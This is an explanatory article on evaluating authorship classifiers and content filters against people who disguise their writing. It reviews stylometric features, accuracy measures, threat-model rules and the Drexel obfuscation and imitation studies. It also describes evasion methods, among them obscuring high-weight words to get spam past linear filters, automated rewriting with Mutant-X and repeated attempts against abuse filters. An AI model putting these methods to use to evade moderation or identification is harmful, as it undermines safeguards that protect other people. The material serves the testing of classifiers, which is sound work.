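# Testing text classifiers against ordinary people who disguise their writing

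## How text classifiers read style and how their accuracy is measured

A text classifier is a program that sorts writing into categories. It might name the likely author of an unsigned letter, block abusive comments, or flag essays that a language model seems to have written. Some classifiers rely mainly on which words a text contains, while others rely on style, the way a person writes regardless of subject. Stylometry is the statistical measurement of style, and a stylometric classifier sorts texts by measurable habits, such as how often a writer uses common words.

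Stylometry began as a tool for settling literary and historical disputes. Its standard example is the *Federalist Papers*, 85 essays supporting the American Constitution that were published anonymously in the late eighteenth century. Twelve of them had two plausible authors, James Madison and Alexander Hamilton. As Suddaby and Ross recount in *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026), the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace counted 70 common grammatical words to decide between them. Most studies favour Madison. Courts in Britain and the United States have since heard stylometric evidence about living people, who may have good reasons to avoid being identified.

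### From words to numbers

A computer compares numbers, so the first step is to count features of the text. For example, the sentence "The dog slept, but the cat did not" has eight words, averaging 3.25 letters, and one comma. A program that labels parts of speech would find two nouns. Five of the eight words ("the" twice, "but", "did" and "not") are function words, the common grammatical words that carry little information about the topic. A program can also count short runs of characters, even across word boundaries. The first three-character runs here are "the", then "he" with the space after it, then "e", the space and "d". Researchers call a run of n characters a character n-gram (a bigram if n is two, a trigram if it is three).

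Each count becomes one entry in a list, which the classifier then uses in place of the text. A single sentence is far too short for the counts to mean much. According to Wang (2023), *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks*, a survey of ways to escape identification, a classifier needs several thousand words of known writing from each candidate author and usually at least several hundred words of the disputed text.

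Function words are useful because a writer needs them on every subject. Researchers have no agreed list of them. Mosteller and Wallace used 70, and many others take the 100 or 200 most frequent words in their collection. A much longer list would start to fill up with topic words. Character n-grams provide more usable features, and they also capture spelling, word endings and punctuation. *CHiPS* (2026), a paper on Romanian texts, makes the usual case for them, that strong attribution systems often rely on features that are easy to extract and hard for authors to control consciously. That is plausible for someone writing normally, but it doesn't mean the counts stay the same when someone tries to write differently. A writer who decides to use short sentences will probably change the rates of "and", "which" and the comma without thinking about them.

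### How a classifier learns

Suppose that Anna and Ben share an office, someone leaves an unsigned note of 200 words, and a classifier compares the note with their old emails using two features, the numbers of commas and uses of "the" per 100 words. Anna's emails average 7 uses of "the" and 3 commas, and Ben's average 4 and 7. These emails are the labelled examples, or training texts, and training consists only of calculating each person's averages. The note has 12 uses of "the" and 8 commas, or 6 and 4 per 100 words. Plotted on a graph, it lies about 1.4 units from Anna's average and 3.6 from Ben's, so the classifier attributes it to Anna.

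Suppose Anna did write the note, but then cut some uses of "the" and added commas until the rates were 4 and 6. The note is now 1 unit from Ben's average and 4.2 from her own, so the same rule attributes it to Ben.

Real classifiers use more features and a more sophisticated rule. A typical older method combines a feature set called Writeprints-Static with a support vector machine. Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt assembled the set in *Adversarial Stylometry* (2012) as an alternative to Writeprints that needs less computation. The full Writeprints feature set runs to tens of thousands of items. "Static" means that the list stays the same whatever texts the classifier sorts. Nearly three quarters of the 557 features in Writeprints-Static are function words.

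| What the program measures | Features |
|---|---|
| Function words | 403 |
| Common character bigrams | 39 |
| Single letters | 26 |
| Parts of speech | 22 |
| Special characters | 21 |
| Common character trigrams | 20 |
| Single digits | 10 |
| Punctuation | 8 |
| Total words, average word length, number of short words | 3 |
| Total characters, share of digits, share of capitals | 3 |
| Vocabulary richness (words that occur only once or twice) | 2 |

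Raw counts would be misleading because a long text has more of everything. In *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026) rebuilt the set with 552 features and divided each text's counts by their total to correct for length. They then rescaled each feature by its average and usual spread, so that a very common word such as "the" does not outweigh a rare mark such as the semicolon. The support vector machine treats each text as a point in a space with one axis per feature, and finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between one author's points and another's. Both studies use a version that allows the boundary to curve.

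Pretrained language models do not need the hand-made list. These are neural networks that have already learned general patterns of language from a very large body of text. Wang and colleagues used one called RoBERTa, whose training material included Wikipedia, books and news. It turns a passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in which each word's contribution depends on the words around it. According to *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026), such embeddings capture local word usage along with wider patterns of syntax and meaning. They can therefore register habits that nobody thought to put on a list. However, a tester cannot check the entry for semicolons to see whether they drove a decision, and because embeddings also capture meaning, the decision may depend partly on topic.

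Older methods can still compete with newer models. *When Writing Style Drifts* (Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues, 2026) compared three approaches on German texts from a fan-fiction site: a classifier with more than 4,000 hand-made features, an embedding model, and a large language model (Gemma 4) trained further on the task. Gemma 4 came first on all seven test sets. When the researchers cut or extended every text to 500 words and gave all three approaches the same, smaller amount of training material, that lead disappeared. The hand-made features then did best on forum posts, though not by a statistically significant margin.

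### Tasks and measures of error

Authorship attribution is the task of choosing a text's author from a list of candidates, called the candidate pool. Anna and Ben make a pool of two. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) distinguishes a closed form of the task, in which the true author is always on the list, from an open form, in which the author may be missing and the method has to detect this. A closed-set program always picks someone on the list, so it would attribute the office note to Anna or Ben even if a visitor had left it.

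Authorship verification is the task of deciding whether two texts have the same author. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) mentions a court case that depended on this question. An asylum-seeker said he had written certain newspaper articles against his government, for which he would have faced persecution at home.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. It means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy of random guessing. With k equally likely candidates, the chance level is 1/k, or 50% for two candidates and about 6% for 17. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that reached over 90% accuracy with 50 candidates and 20% with 100,000. The 20% result is arguably more impressive, since a random guess among 100,000 candidates is right 0.001% of the time.

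Accuracy also doesn't show how close a decision was. In a demonstration with 17 writers, Wang tested a function-word classifier on a sample he had held out of its training. The classifier ranked the true author first with an estimated probability of about 0.18, roughly three times the chance level. An accuracy table counts this as a correct answer, the same as one with a probability of 0.99.

To measure a classifier's accuracy, a tester needs texts by known authors that were not used in training. Cross-validation gets them by holding out part of the training collection at a time. A tester with 100 texts might split them into ten groups of ten, train the classifier on nine groups, test it on the tenth, and repeat until every group has been tested. If 82 of the 100 answers are right, the cross-validated accuracy is 82%. Wang and colleagues measured a cross-validated accuracy of 82.1% for Writeprints-Static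 with 40 candidates, where the chance level is 2.5%.

The weakness of cross-validation is that the test texts resemble the training texts in more than authorship. *A Call for Clarity in Contemporary Authorship Attribution Evaluation* (Riddell, Wang and Juola, 2021) gives the example of newspaper reporters, who tend to have a regular beat. A classifier that appears to identify reporters by their style may partly be using their usual subjects, even when its features are supposed to exclude content.

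Filters and detectors need measures beyond accuracy, because the texts they look for are often a minority. Suppose a forum receives 1,000 comments, 100 of them abusive, and a filter flags 120, of which 80 are abusive.

- Precision is the share of flagged texts that deserved the flag, here 80 of 120, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of the wanted texts that the filter caught, here 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of innocent texts that the filter wrongly flagged, here 40 of 900, or 4.4%. For a detector of AI-written text, the innocent texts are the ones that people wrote themselves.

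This filter's accuracy is 94%, only four points above the 90% that a filter that never flagged anything would score. Wang notes that researchers usually report accuracy when the categories are of similar size and add precision, recall and related scores when they are not. One related score, F1, combines precision and recall in a number from 0 to 1. Researchers do not always use these terms consistently. Brennan and colleagues call their main figure "precision", but Wang and colleagues call it "accuracy" when comparing their own results with it.

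### Disguise and what it is not

Cooperative data are texts whose writers were not trying to mislead the classifier. Disguise is any deliberate change to one's writing that is meant to mislead it, and it takes two forms. In obfuscation, the writer tries to make her own style unrecognisable without aiming for any other particular style. In imitation, she tries to make the text pass for the work of a specific other author, which Brennan and colleagues compare to framing somebody.

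If the pool contains only Anna and Ben, obfuscation and imitation have the same result, because any answer other than Anna is Ben. In a pool of 40, an obfuscator succeeds if the program names any of the other 39 people, which a random guess would do 97.5% of the time. An imitator succeeds only if the program names one particular person, which a random guess would do 2.5% of the time. A single success rate for both would therefore be hard to interpret.

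A non-expert is a writer with no training in stylometry or programming and no inside knowledge of the classifier. They can still have a strong motive, plenty of time and access to a free translation site.

Disguising one's writing style is different from lying about facts. A whistleblower may disguise her style in an entirely truthful letter, and a hoaxer may invent everything but write as he usually does. The blog "Gay Girl in Damascus" was written by an American posing as a Syrian woman, and Brennan and colleagues report that stylometry still linked it strongly to samples of his own writing.

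Accidental misspelling is not disguise either, and it may even help to identify a writer. Wang discusses an anonymous review of a games company that contains the phrase "a total value 3 billion dollars", where the missing "of" is a slip that could help to identify the author. Deliberately misspelling an insult to get it past a filter does count as disguise, but a tester who has only the text may be unable to tell it from a typing error.

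It is harder to tell disguise from an ordinary change of style, such as from a letter to a report, because both can lead to the same wrong answer. Suddaby and Ross left Percy Shelley's essays out of their comparison texts because the essays were so unlike his novels that including them made attribution less accurate. Kiefer and colleagues' best model for reviews had an F1 score of 0.89 when it was trained on reviews, and about 0.2 less when it was trained on stories or forum posts instead. The score was also lower for reviews written further apart in time, falling from 0.90 for pairs less than a year apart to 0.69 for pairs nine to ten years apart. Even typing into a browser's text box instead of a word processor can make a difference, according to earlier work that Wang and colleagues cite.

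### The assumption behind most accuracy figures

Most published accuracy figures come from tests on texts whose writers were not trying to disguise their style. This is easy to overlook because the assumption is implicit in the choice of texts and seldom stated alongside the figures. *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* (2022) notes that most stylometric research assumes both that everyone has a distinctive style, which is the better-known premise, and that authors do not try to hide theirs. Wang lists a related condition for attribution, that nobody has thoroughly edited the disputed text.

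For old documents, it is often reasonable to assume that the writer was not trying to defeat a classifier. Madison could hardly have foreseen that anyone would count his function words. An employee who posts a complaint about her company today may well expect this kind of analysis, or at least suspect that colleagues will recognize her phrasing. In *Detecting Hoaxes, Frauds, and Deception in Writing Style Online*, Afroz, Brennan and Greenstadt therefore limit their claim of high accuracy to "non-adversarial scenarios", where the writer is not working against the classifier. More cross-validation on the same collection cannot remove that limit, because all its texts come from cooperative writers. A tester has to obtain texts from people who were trying to mislead, as Brennan and colleagues did at Drexel University with untrained volunteers and paid participants.

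## Deciding what the test must cover

Before collecting disguised text, a tester has to decide what the result should show. People who quote an accuracy figure usually want it to predict how well the classifier will work in use. That prediction needs three premises:

1. The texts that the classifier meets in use resemble the texts in the test.
2. Writers do not change how they write because a classifier will read them.
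3. An error matters equally whoever wrote the text.

Any one of these can be false while the other two are true.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) discuss the first premise as the "stationarity assumption" in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*. A cross-validated accuracy carries over only to later texts with the same statistical pattern as the collection it came from. The assumption can fail even when nobody is hiding anything. For instance, the content of legitimate email changes over time, so a spam filter may start to block honest messages about a subject that was rare in its training data.

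The second premise can fail even if the test texts were a perfect sample. Suppose a forum tests its abuse filter on a random selection of last week's comments. New comments look just like these when the filter goes live, but a few days later some members notice that their insults are not appearing and start to respell them. Better sampling could not have prevented this, because nobody had a reason to respell insults this way until the filter existed. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) treat such cases as an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. Their paper, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, is a critique of work on inputs designed to mislead classifiers.

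The third premise is that some mistakes do more harm than others. Two spam filters that each make 20 mistakes in 1,000 emails are both 98% accurate. But if one blocks 20 legitimate emails and the other lets 20 advertisements through, most people would much rather have the second. Biggio and colleagues therefore judge spam filters only at settings that block no more than 10% of legitimate mail. Similarly, a company that wants to trace one leaker gains little from a program that correctly attributes 999 harmless comments but gets the leak wrong.

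### The share of writers who hide

A simple formula shows how far an overall accuracy figure can mislead. Let q be the share of texts in use that are disguised, Ac the accuracy on cooperative texts and Ad the accuracy on disguised ones. The overall accuracy A is then

A = (1 − q)Ac + qAd

This follows from how Biggio and colleagues model texts under attack, as a mixture of altered and unaltered ones. They assume that the unaltered texts keep their earlier pattern, which is the first premise. If that premise is false, Ac will be wrong too.

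In an experiment with ten candidate authors, Wang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 36.6% on essays by people who were not told to disguise their style, and 14.0% on essays by people who were trying to hide it. If 10% of writers hid their style, the overall accuracy would be 0.9 × 36.6% + 0.1 × 14.0%, or 34.3%. That is a fall of only 2.3 points, which a tester could easily attribute to chance or to slightly harder texts.

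If 100 of 1,000 texts are disguised, the program identifies the right author for about 343 of the 1,000, compared with 366 if none are disguised. It identifies the right author for 14 of the 100 disguised texts, when random guessing would get 10, and attributes the other 86 to people who didn't write them.

With these figures, more than a fifth of all writers would have to disguise their writing before overall accuracy fell by five points. The people who run a classifier could track its average accuracy for years without noticing that it hardly works on the writers they most want to identify.

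The tester will rarely know q. A successful disguise may look like ordinary writing, so counting only the disguised texts people notice gives too low a number. The share also varies by use, and is probably small among restaurant reviews and much larger among anonymous complaints about a manager. Biggio and colleagues doubt that designers can predict how many attacks a classifier will face, or of which kinds. They recommend a what-if analysis, in which the designer simulates several plausible situations and measures the classifier's performance in each. In their spam example, they assume that spammers alter every spam email and that nobody alters legitimate mail.

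Anyone can put several values of q into the formula in this way, but Ad has to come from disguised texts.

### When cooperative accuracy is enough

One reasonable objection is that many users of stylometry study texts by dead writers, who could not react to a classifier. For most of these texts, q is zero or close to it, and the formula reduces to A = Ac. It would be unfair to reject a careful study of the *Federalist Papers* because an ordinary person today might fool the same program.

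The objection is right about the *Federalist Papers*. Wang describes an experiment in which Kacmarcik and Gamon changed a standard method's attribution of the papers by altering 14 words per thousand. This is no reason to doubt Madison's authorship, because the researchers worked out which words mattered most to the method and altered those, which Madison could not have done.

A historian still has to check that the author was cooperative, because anonymity alone doesn't show whether a writer disguised their style. The *Letters of Junius*, another classic subject of stylometry, attacked British ministers under a pseudonym around 1770. Their author wrote long before stylometric software existed, but he had good reason to fear that readers who knew his prose would recognize it. Other people hide their name and little else. When J. K. Rowling published a detective novel as Robert Galbraith,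 whatever she did to keep the secret left some of her writing habits intact. Wang recounts that an analysis of the novel's common words and four-character sequences pointed to her, and she later confirmed that she had written it.

The first premise also needs checking for old texts. *Josephine Mutzenbacher* is a pornographic novel published anonymously in Austria in 1906, and scholars at first attributed it to Felix Salten. A recent study attributed it to Ernst Klein instead, using the Delta method, which relies chiefly on function words. Rebora and Salgaro (2026), in *Stylometry and pornographic novels*, repeated the analysis and found that the result depended mainly on including Klein's own pornographic novels among the comparison texts. Those novels use first-person pronouns unusually often, which produced the attribution, so the method may have matched the book's genre rather than its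 author.

Accuracy measured on cooperative writers can be a sound guide to other cooperative writers if the comparison texts are suitable. But it is a mistake to quote the same figure for an employee's unsigned complaint, because the employee may have disguised their writing.

### Repeated tries

Some writers get more than one chance. Suppose that each attempt gets past the classifier with probability e, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds of the next. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − e)^k, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

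1 − (1 − e)^k

If e is 0.2 and k is 5, this is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. With ten tries it is 89%. A tester who allowed each participant only one try would report that the filter stopped 80% of them, although two thirds would get through with five tries.

The calculation assumes that the writer gets feedback. A forum member can see whether a comment has appeared and stop at the first success. Someone who writes an anonymous letter usually has to send it without knowing whether a classifier would identify her, and each further letter raises her risk. If a program identifies each of her disguised letters with probability 14%, the probability that it identifies her at least once in five letters is 1 − 0.86^5, or 53%.

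The assumption that tries are independent is often a poor one. Writers may differ in skill, which Wang and colleagues suggest as one reason their participants' disguises varied in quality. If a fifth of writers always succeed and the rest never do, the success rate is 20% on the first try and still 20% after five. If half of writers succeed 40% of the time and the other half never do, the rate is again 20% on the first try but 46% after five. Drafts that differ by only a word or two will also tend to fail together. In all these cases the formula gives too high a figure.

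Learning has the opposite effect, because someone who finds a spelling that works can reuse it and tell others, so later attempts may succeed far more often than the first. The formula can show how quickly the risk could grow, but a tester who needs to know the risk over five tries should let people make five tries and count the successes.

### What to fix in advance

The answer for repeated tries depends on the rules of the test, as does the answer for Ad. Gilmer and colleagues complain that many papers proposing defences for classifiers never stated exactly what an attacker could do. Other researchers then broke the defences, and clearer rules might have prevented some of this repeated proposing and breaking. A test with human writers also needs clear rules, set in advance. Otherwise, the tester could dismiss any successful disguise afterwards as cheating.

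Biggio and colleagues describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. The American standards agency NIST (2025) uses the same three headings in its classification of attacks on machine learning. Applying these headings to people who disguise their writing leads to six decisions about what the test must cover.

- The writer needs a goal. In authorship attribution, this means choosing between obfuscation and imitation. In a test of an abuse filter, the tester has to decide whether one particular comment must get through or whether any insult will do.
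- Knowledge comes in parts. Biggio and colleagues list the training data, the features, the learning method, the trained classifier's settings and any feedback from it. A non-expert has no inside knowledge of the first four, but may have read somewhere that such programs count common words. The tester should keep a record of everything the participants learn.
- The permitted tools should match what people really have. These might include a thesaurus, a translation site, a language model or a helpful friend. A friend who rewrites the text breaks one of Wang's conditions for authorship identification, that the text has a single author, but that won't stop a real writer from asking.
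- Time matters because effort does. A paid volunteer with half an hour to spare is a weak stand-in for someone who could lose her job and has a month to prepare.
- The number of tries should come with a description of the feedback. NIST notes that a query may return only a label or also the model's confidence. A writer who watches the score fall from 0.9 to 0.6 knows that an edit helped, even though the filter still blocks the text.
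- The tester must decide whether the meaning has to survive and who will judge that. As Wang points out, a writer could evade identification by scrambling the text with random words, but then nobody would understand the message.

The last condition can be interpreted strictly or loosely. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish an attacker who must preserve the content of a given item from one who may create anything that carries the required content. A whistleblower has to report certain facts but can usually choose the order, the examples and the length. Asking her to edit an existing letter sentence by sentence would take away most of that freedom.

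Gilmer and colleagues also ask researchers to name at least one realistic situation that fits their rules. This helps catch rules that seem sensible individually but are unrealistic in combination. An employee with a complaint might have weeks to write, one chance to send it and no feedback. A forum member might make a dozen attempts in ten minutes and see the result of each. A test that gave participants half an hour, one attempt and no feedback would match the employee's situation except for the shorter time, and would have little bearing on the forum member's.

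Test designers can also ask whether a real person would bother with the permitted method. Gilmer and colleagues observe that knocking over a stop sign is easier and more reliable than making a self-driving car misread it with subtle stickers, a method on which researchers have spent much effort. Similarly, an employee who can ask someone in another department to write the complaint may not need to study her own use of semicolons.

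### Three kinds of test

A tester can use texts that people wrote for their own purposes, ask people to disguise their writing, or have a program search for the changes that make the classifier fail most often.

| Test | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural text | Accuracy on similar texts by cooperative writers | Accuracy on disguised texts |
| Human disguise | That people like the participants can mislead the classifier, and roughly how often | That more skilled, motivated or persistent people would fail |
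| Algorithmic search | That damaging changes exist; if the search is exact, the worst result within the permitted changes | That ordinary people would find those changes; if the search is approximate, that nothing worse exists |

Natural text is easy to collect and has the variety of real use. But the tester usually has no record of which writers were disguising their writing, so they cannot calculate Ac and Ad separately, even from a large collection.

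Successful and failed disguises differ in how much they show about a classifier. If someone with no training misleads it, the classifier has a weakness that takes no expertise to exploit, whether or not that person is typical. Testers still need some evidence that the disguise caused the error, because a program that is right 36.6% of the time on undisguised essays gets most of those wrong too. A control group can provide that evidence.

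The tester learns less if every participant fails. If the true success rate were 9.5%, 30 volunteers would still all fail to get past a filter about one time in twenty, so this result doesn't rule out that nearly one writer in ten would get through. The calculation also holds only if the volunteers are a fair sample of the people who will face the filter. Someone with a stronger motive, a better idea or more attempts might get through, so no number of failures by non-experts shows that a classifier is safe.

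An algorithmic search seems to offer a way round this, because it looks for the worst case directly, and for some simple classifiers it can find it. The spam filters that Biggio and colleagues tested are linear: each word has a weight, and the filter adds up the weights of the words present. Suppose "free" counts 3 towards spam, "prize" counts 2, "meeting" counts 2.5 against, and the filter blocks any email with a total of zero or more. An email containing "free" and "prize" scores 5. The most damaging single change is to obscure "free", which lowers the score to 2. The next is to insert "meeting", which lowers it to −0.5, and the email gets through. Changing the words with the largest weights first always lowers the score as far as any spammer could with the same number of changes. When the researchers applied this method to real emails, changing 30 to 50 words, depending on the filter,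 was enough to get every spam email through.

This is strong evidence about the filters but not about people, because the simulated spammer knows every weight and the program can change the list of words directly without producing a readable email. Kacmarcik and Gamon's experiment on the *Federalist Papers* has the same limitation. According to Wang, they altered word frequencies rather than the essays themselves, so it is unclear whether the method would work on prose.

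For more complex classifiers, the search is usually approximate, so it may miss the worst changes and make the classifier look safer than it is. Gilmer and colleagues call the resulting scores "potentially loose bounds (in the wrong direction)". They count 18 published defences that later work showed to be weaker than their inventors had reported. Most of that research concerns images, and its standard setup allows only small changes to an existing example. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, gives a practical reason for this limit. Paying people to label every altered input is slow and expensive, whereas an input that has barely changed can keep its old label. In authorship tests, the label stays correct anyway, because Anna remains the author however she changes her sentences. But in a test of an abuse filter, somebody has to check that an altered insult is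 still an insult.

Programs can also search for changes to real text. Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022), in *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation*, took 100 posts from each of 15 bloggers, trained a classifier on 80 posts per blogger and tested it on the other 20. It attributed 76.7% of the original test posts correctly, compared with 6.7% by chance. One rewriting program, DS-PAN, applied fixed rules, such as expanding contractions and deleting remarks in brackets, and lowered the accuracy to 50.7%. Another, Mutant-X, lowered it to 44.3% by editing each post repeatedly, guided by the probability that a classifier gave to the true author and an automatic estimate of whether the post had kept its meaning. Both of these lower figures are for a classifier trained only on original posts.

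Guided by a classifier, Mutant-X reduced accuracy by about two fifths. The untrained writers whom Wang and colleagues recruited had no classifier to guide them and reduced it by about three fifths. The two experiments used different texts, classifiers and numbers of candidates, so they do not show that people are better at this than programs. But they make it hard to treat the result of a program's search as a limit on what people can do. Gilmer and colleagues recommend a related check, that an attacker with fewer restrictions should never appear to do worse than one with more. Mutant-X had more information than the volunteers, but it could only edit existing posts, while they could plan a new essay from its first sentence.

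## Collecting disguised text from untrained writers

To measure accuracy on disguised text, a tester needs both disguised passages and ordinary writing by the same known authors. Archives rarely contain both, so researchers have asked people to disguise their writing. The best-known collections come from Drexel University, where Michael Brennan and Rachel Greenstadt published their first results in 2009.

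### The first Drexel experiment

In *Practical Attacks Against Authorship Recognition Techniques*, Brennan and Greenstadt worked with 15 people who had no expertise in stylometry, linguistics or literature. Each submitted about 5,000 words of earlier writing, such as school essays and reports for work, which the researchers cut into 500-word passages. They accepted only formal writing, because slang and abbreviations might have caused errors unrelated to disguise.

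Each participant then wrote two new texts of 500 words. In the obfuscation task, they described their neighbourhood to a friend who had never been there and tried to hide their identity through their writing style. In the imitation task, they read 2,500 words of *The Road*, a novel by Cormac McCarthy, and narrated their own day in his style, in the third person, starting from when they got out of bed. The researchers chose easy subjects so that participants could think about style rather than content, and chose McCarthy because his style is distinctive enough for an amateur to attempt. For example, one complete sentence in the excerpt is "Charred and limbless trunks of trees stretching away on every side." Participants spent about 30 to 40 minutes on the disguises.

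Everyone in Brennan and Greenstadt's study did the obfuscation task first, because the researchers feared that people who had just imitated McCarthy would imitate him again when asked to hide their style. With a fixed order, though, any practice or tiredness affects only the second task, which makes the two kinds of disguise harder to compare. Giving each writer a single task avoids both problems. According to Wang, a later replication did this and found obfuscation slightly more effective than imitation, whereas Brennan and Greenstadt had found the opposite.

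They tested three programs. Signature, which anyone could download, compared letters, word lengths and punctuation, and picked the author whose counts differed least from those of the disputed text. A neural network used a handful of simple measurements, such as average sentence length. The third program used writers' choices between synonyms. For each word that the disputed text shared with an author's known writing, it multiplied the number of shared uses by the number of synonyms the word has, then picked the author with the highest total. If a dictionary lists five synonyms for "verdant" and none for "Tuesday", one shared use of "verdant" adds 5 to an author's total, while four shared uses of "Tuesday" add nothing.

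On ordinary passages, with two to five candidate authors, Signature averaged 95% accuracy, the neural network 78.5% and the synonym program about 92%. On obfuscated passages, only three of the twelve combinations of program and number of candidates did better than chance. The highest accuracy was 62.5%, for Signature with two candidates. That test used eight passages from four pairs of authors, so Signature got five right, while random guessing would average four. On imitations, the programs identified the true author less than 5% of the time on average. They attributed between 68% and 91% of the imitations to McCarthy, depending on the program.

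### Forty-five paid writers

With so few passages, one lucky answer could change a result by several points. Brennan, Greenstadt and Sadia Afroz therefore repeated the experiment with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. They asked each worker for at least 6,500 words of earlier writing. It had to be scholarly, with few quotations, and could not include laboratory reports, exam answers or anything in another person's style. The two disguise tasks and their order stayed the same, except that the neighbourhood description was now supposed to be part of a college application. The whole job took about an hour on average.

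Workers received $3, plus a $2 bonus if their submission met the quality guidelines. Neither payment depended on whether the disguise worked, so a worker who wanted to earn the $5 quickly had good reason to choose her essays carefully but little reason to write a second draft of the neighbourhood description. A tester could give participants a stronger motive to disguise their writing well by paying a bonus for each passage the classifier gets wrong, as long as nonsense doesn't qualify.

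The researchers kept 45 of the 100 submissions. They removed people for not following the directions, but not for writing badly. This rule is sensible if the tester applies it before seeing any classifier results. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to find fault with submissions that worsen the average result. Even when applied early, the rule affects whom the results describe, because the 45 people who followed the detailed instructions may also have disguised their writing more carefully than the other 55. A tester should at least report how many people they excluded and why.

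Checking submissions also matters because workers may hand in earlier writing that isn't their own. If a worker submitted 6,500 words of her roommate's essays, she would appear to be very good at disguise, because the classifier would be comparing her new passages with someone else's style. Cross-validation would not reveal the problem, since the roommate's essays would all match one another.

The 45 submissions form the Extended-Brennan-Greenstadt corpus (a corpus is a collection of texts for research), which other researchers can download.

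### How far accuracy fell

For the larger experiment, Brennan and colleagues kept the neural network and the synonym program but replaced Signature with a support vector machine that used the 557 Writeprints-Static features. They tested pools of 5 to 40 authors, in steps of five. For each size, they drew 1,000 different sets of authors from the 45 and averaged the results.

Averaging over many sets matters because some groups of people are easier to tell apart than others. In the 2009 experiment, all three programs were more accurate on ordinary text with five candidates than with four, although a larger pool should be harder. Brennan and Greenstadt attributed this to the particular people in the sets. But 1,000 sets are not 1,000 independent experiments, because any two pools of 40 drawn from the same 45 people share at least 35 members, and all the pools reuse the same 45 obfuscated passages.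 Brennan and colleagues give a standard error, or typical chance variation, of 3.1%. If a classifier's true accuracy on obfuscated passages were 15%, the result for 45 writers would typically be about five points off by chance, however many pools the tester drew.

On ordinary passages, the support vector machine was the most accurate program overall in tenfold cross-validation, and the synonym program also did very well. The neural network's accuracy fell from 63% with five candidates to 25% with 40, still ten times chance. The researchers then trained each program on all the earlier writing by the authors in a pool and tested it on the passages those authors had obfuscated. The accuracy of the neural network and the synonym program dropped to about chance.

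In their results section, Brennan and colleagues report that the support vector machine stayed above chance, and they call it the first true instance of a method that resists disguise. This contradicts their abstract, where they write that obfuscation reduces the techniques to "the level of random guessing", and their conclusion, where they apply this to all the methods. The results section is the better guide. Wang reports that a later analysis of the same passages, with the features properly rescaled, reached about 35% accuracy with five candidates (chance is 20%) and about 15% with 40 (chance is 2.5%).

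These figures can support different conclusions. Someone who disguised a letter in an office of 40 people would escape this classifier about 85% of the time. Her employer would still be six times as likely to pick the right person with the classifier as by choosing at random, but if he treated its answer as proof, he would usually accuse an innocent employee.

False accusations would also fall on some people more than others. Brennan and colleagues noticed that the programs often attributed obfuscated passages to the same few authors whenever those authors were in the pool. They speculate about whether software could create a "generic" style. An employee who writes plainly could often be blamed for letters that other people disguised, so it is worth recording which wrong names the program gives as well as how often it is wrong.

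### How hard is it to pass for McCarthy?

To measure how well imitation worked, Brennan and colleagues added McCarthy's writing to the training texts for this test only. Their abstract gives a success rate of up to 67%, depending on the classifier. Wang puts the rate at about half for the neural network and the synonym program. The support vector machine was generally half as likely as the other programs to name McCarthy.

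McCarthy was an unusually easy target. The other candidates' training texts were scholarly essays, and his came from a novel. A third-person story about somebody getting out of bed looks more like a novel than a term paper, even if its author doesn't try to sound like McCarthy. His training texts also included the excerpt that the participants had just read, so anyone who borrowed a few of its words would have scored well on the synonym program, which adds up shared vocabulary. The result therefore doesn't show that an untrained writer could frame any chosen person half the time after an hour's work, which would be a serious problem for courts.

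Framing a colleague whose emails resemble everybody else's could be much harder. A tester worried about framing should pick a target from the real candidate pool and use the same kind of text for the target as for the other candidates.

### What the writers changed

In informal conversations after both experiments, many participants said they had tried to hide by "dumbing down" their writing, using shorter sentences and less descriptive words. For the imitation, they said they had aimed for descriptive and grim language.

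Brennan and colleagues checked these accounts against the texts. For each feature, they compared its average value in ordinary documents, freg, with its average in disguised documents, fadv, using the formula

C = 100(fadv − freg)/(freg + 1)

If the average sentence length fell from 20 words to 15, C would be 100 × (15 − 20)/(20 + 1), or −23.8. An ordinary percentage change would be −25%. The added 1 prevents division by zero, since some features never occur in the ordinary texts.

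The added 1 has little effect on C for common features but can have a large effect for rare ones. If a writer doubles her use of semicolons from 2 to 4 per 1,000 words, C is 100 × 2/3, or 67. If the tester counts per 100 words instead, the same change is from 0.2 to 0.4, and C is only 17. Because C depends partly on the unit of measurement, it is a poor way to rank a rare feature against a common one. Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. If half the writers use five more commas per 100 words and the other half use five fewer, C is zero.

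The features that changed most were word length, syllables per word, the number and length of sentences, readability scores, and the rates of personal pronouns, adjectives and verbs. In both tasks, the disguised texts were easier to read than the ordinary ones, with shorter words and sentences. Everyone used more personal pronouns and verbs in the imitations. Personal pronouns are function words, which people supposedly use without thinking, but Brennan and colleagues believe the increase probably came from the instruction to write in the third person. The shorter sentences in the imitations probably came from copying McCarthy, who often uses them. The study had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the simpler language in the neighbourhood descriptions came from disguise and how much from the subject.

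People may simplify rather than elaborate because, as Juola (2012) points out in *Detecting Stylistic Deception*, nobody can pretend to a larger vocabulary than they have, whereas anyone can avoid long words. If most people simplify, their disguised texts may also resemble one another, and Juola used the texts from the first experiment to test whether a program can detect this.

### Why a few conscious changes defeat nine features

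The neural network's feature set, Basic-9, measures the number of characters, sentences and different words, lexical density (the share of content words), syllables per word, average sentence length and readability. Brennan and colleagues note that most of the features people changed belong to this set. Many of these features also change together.

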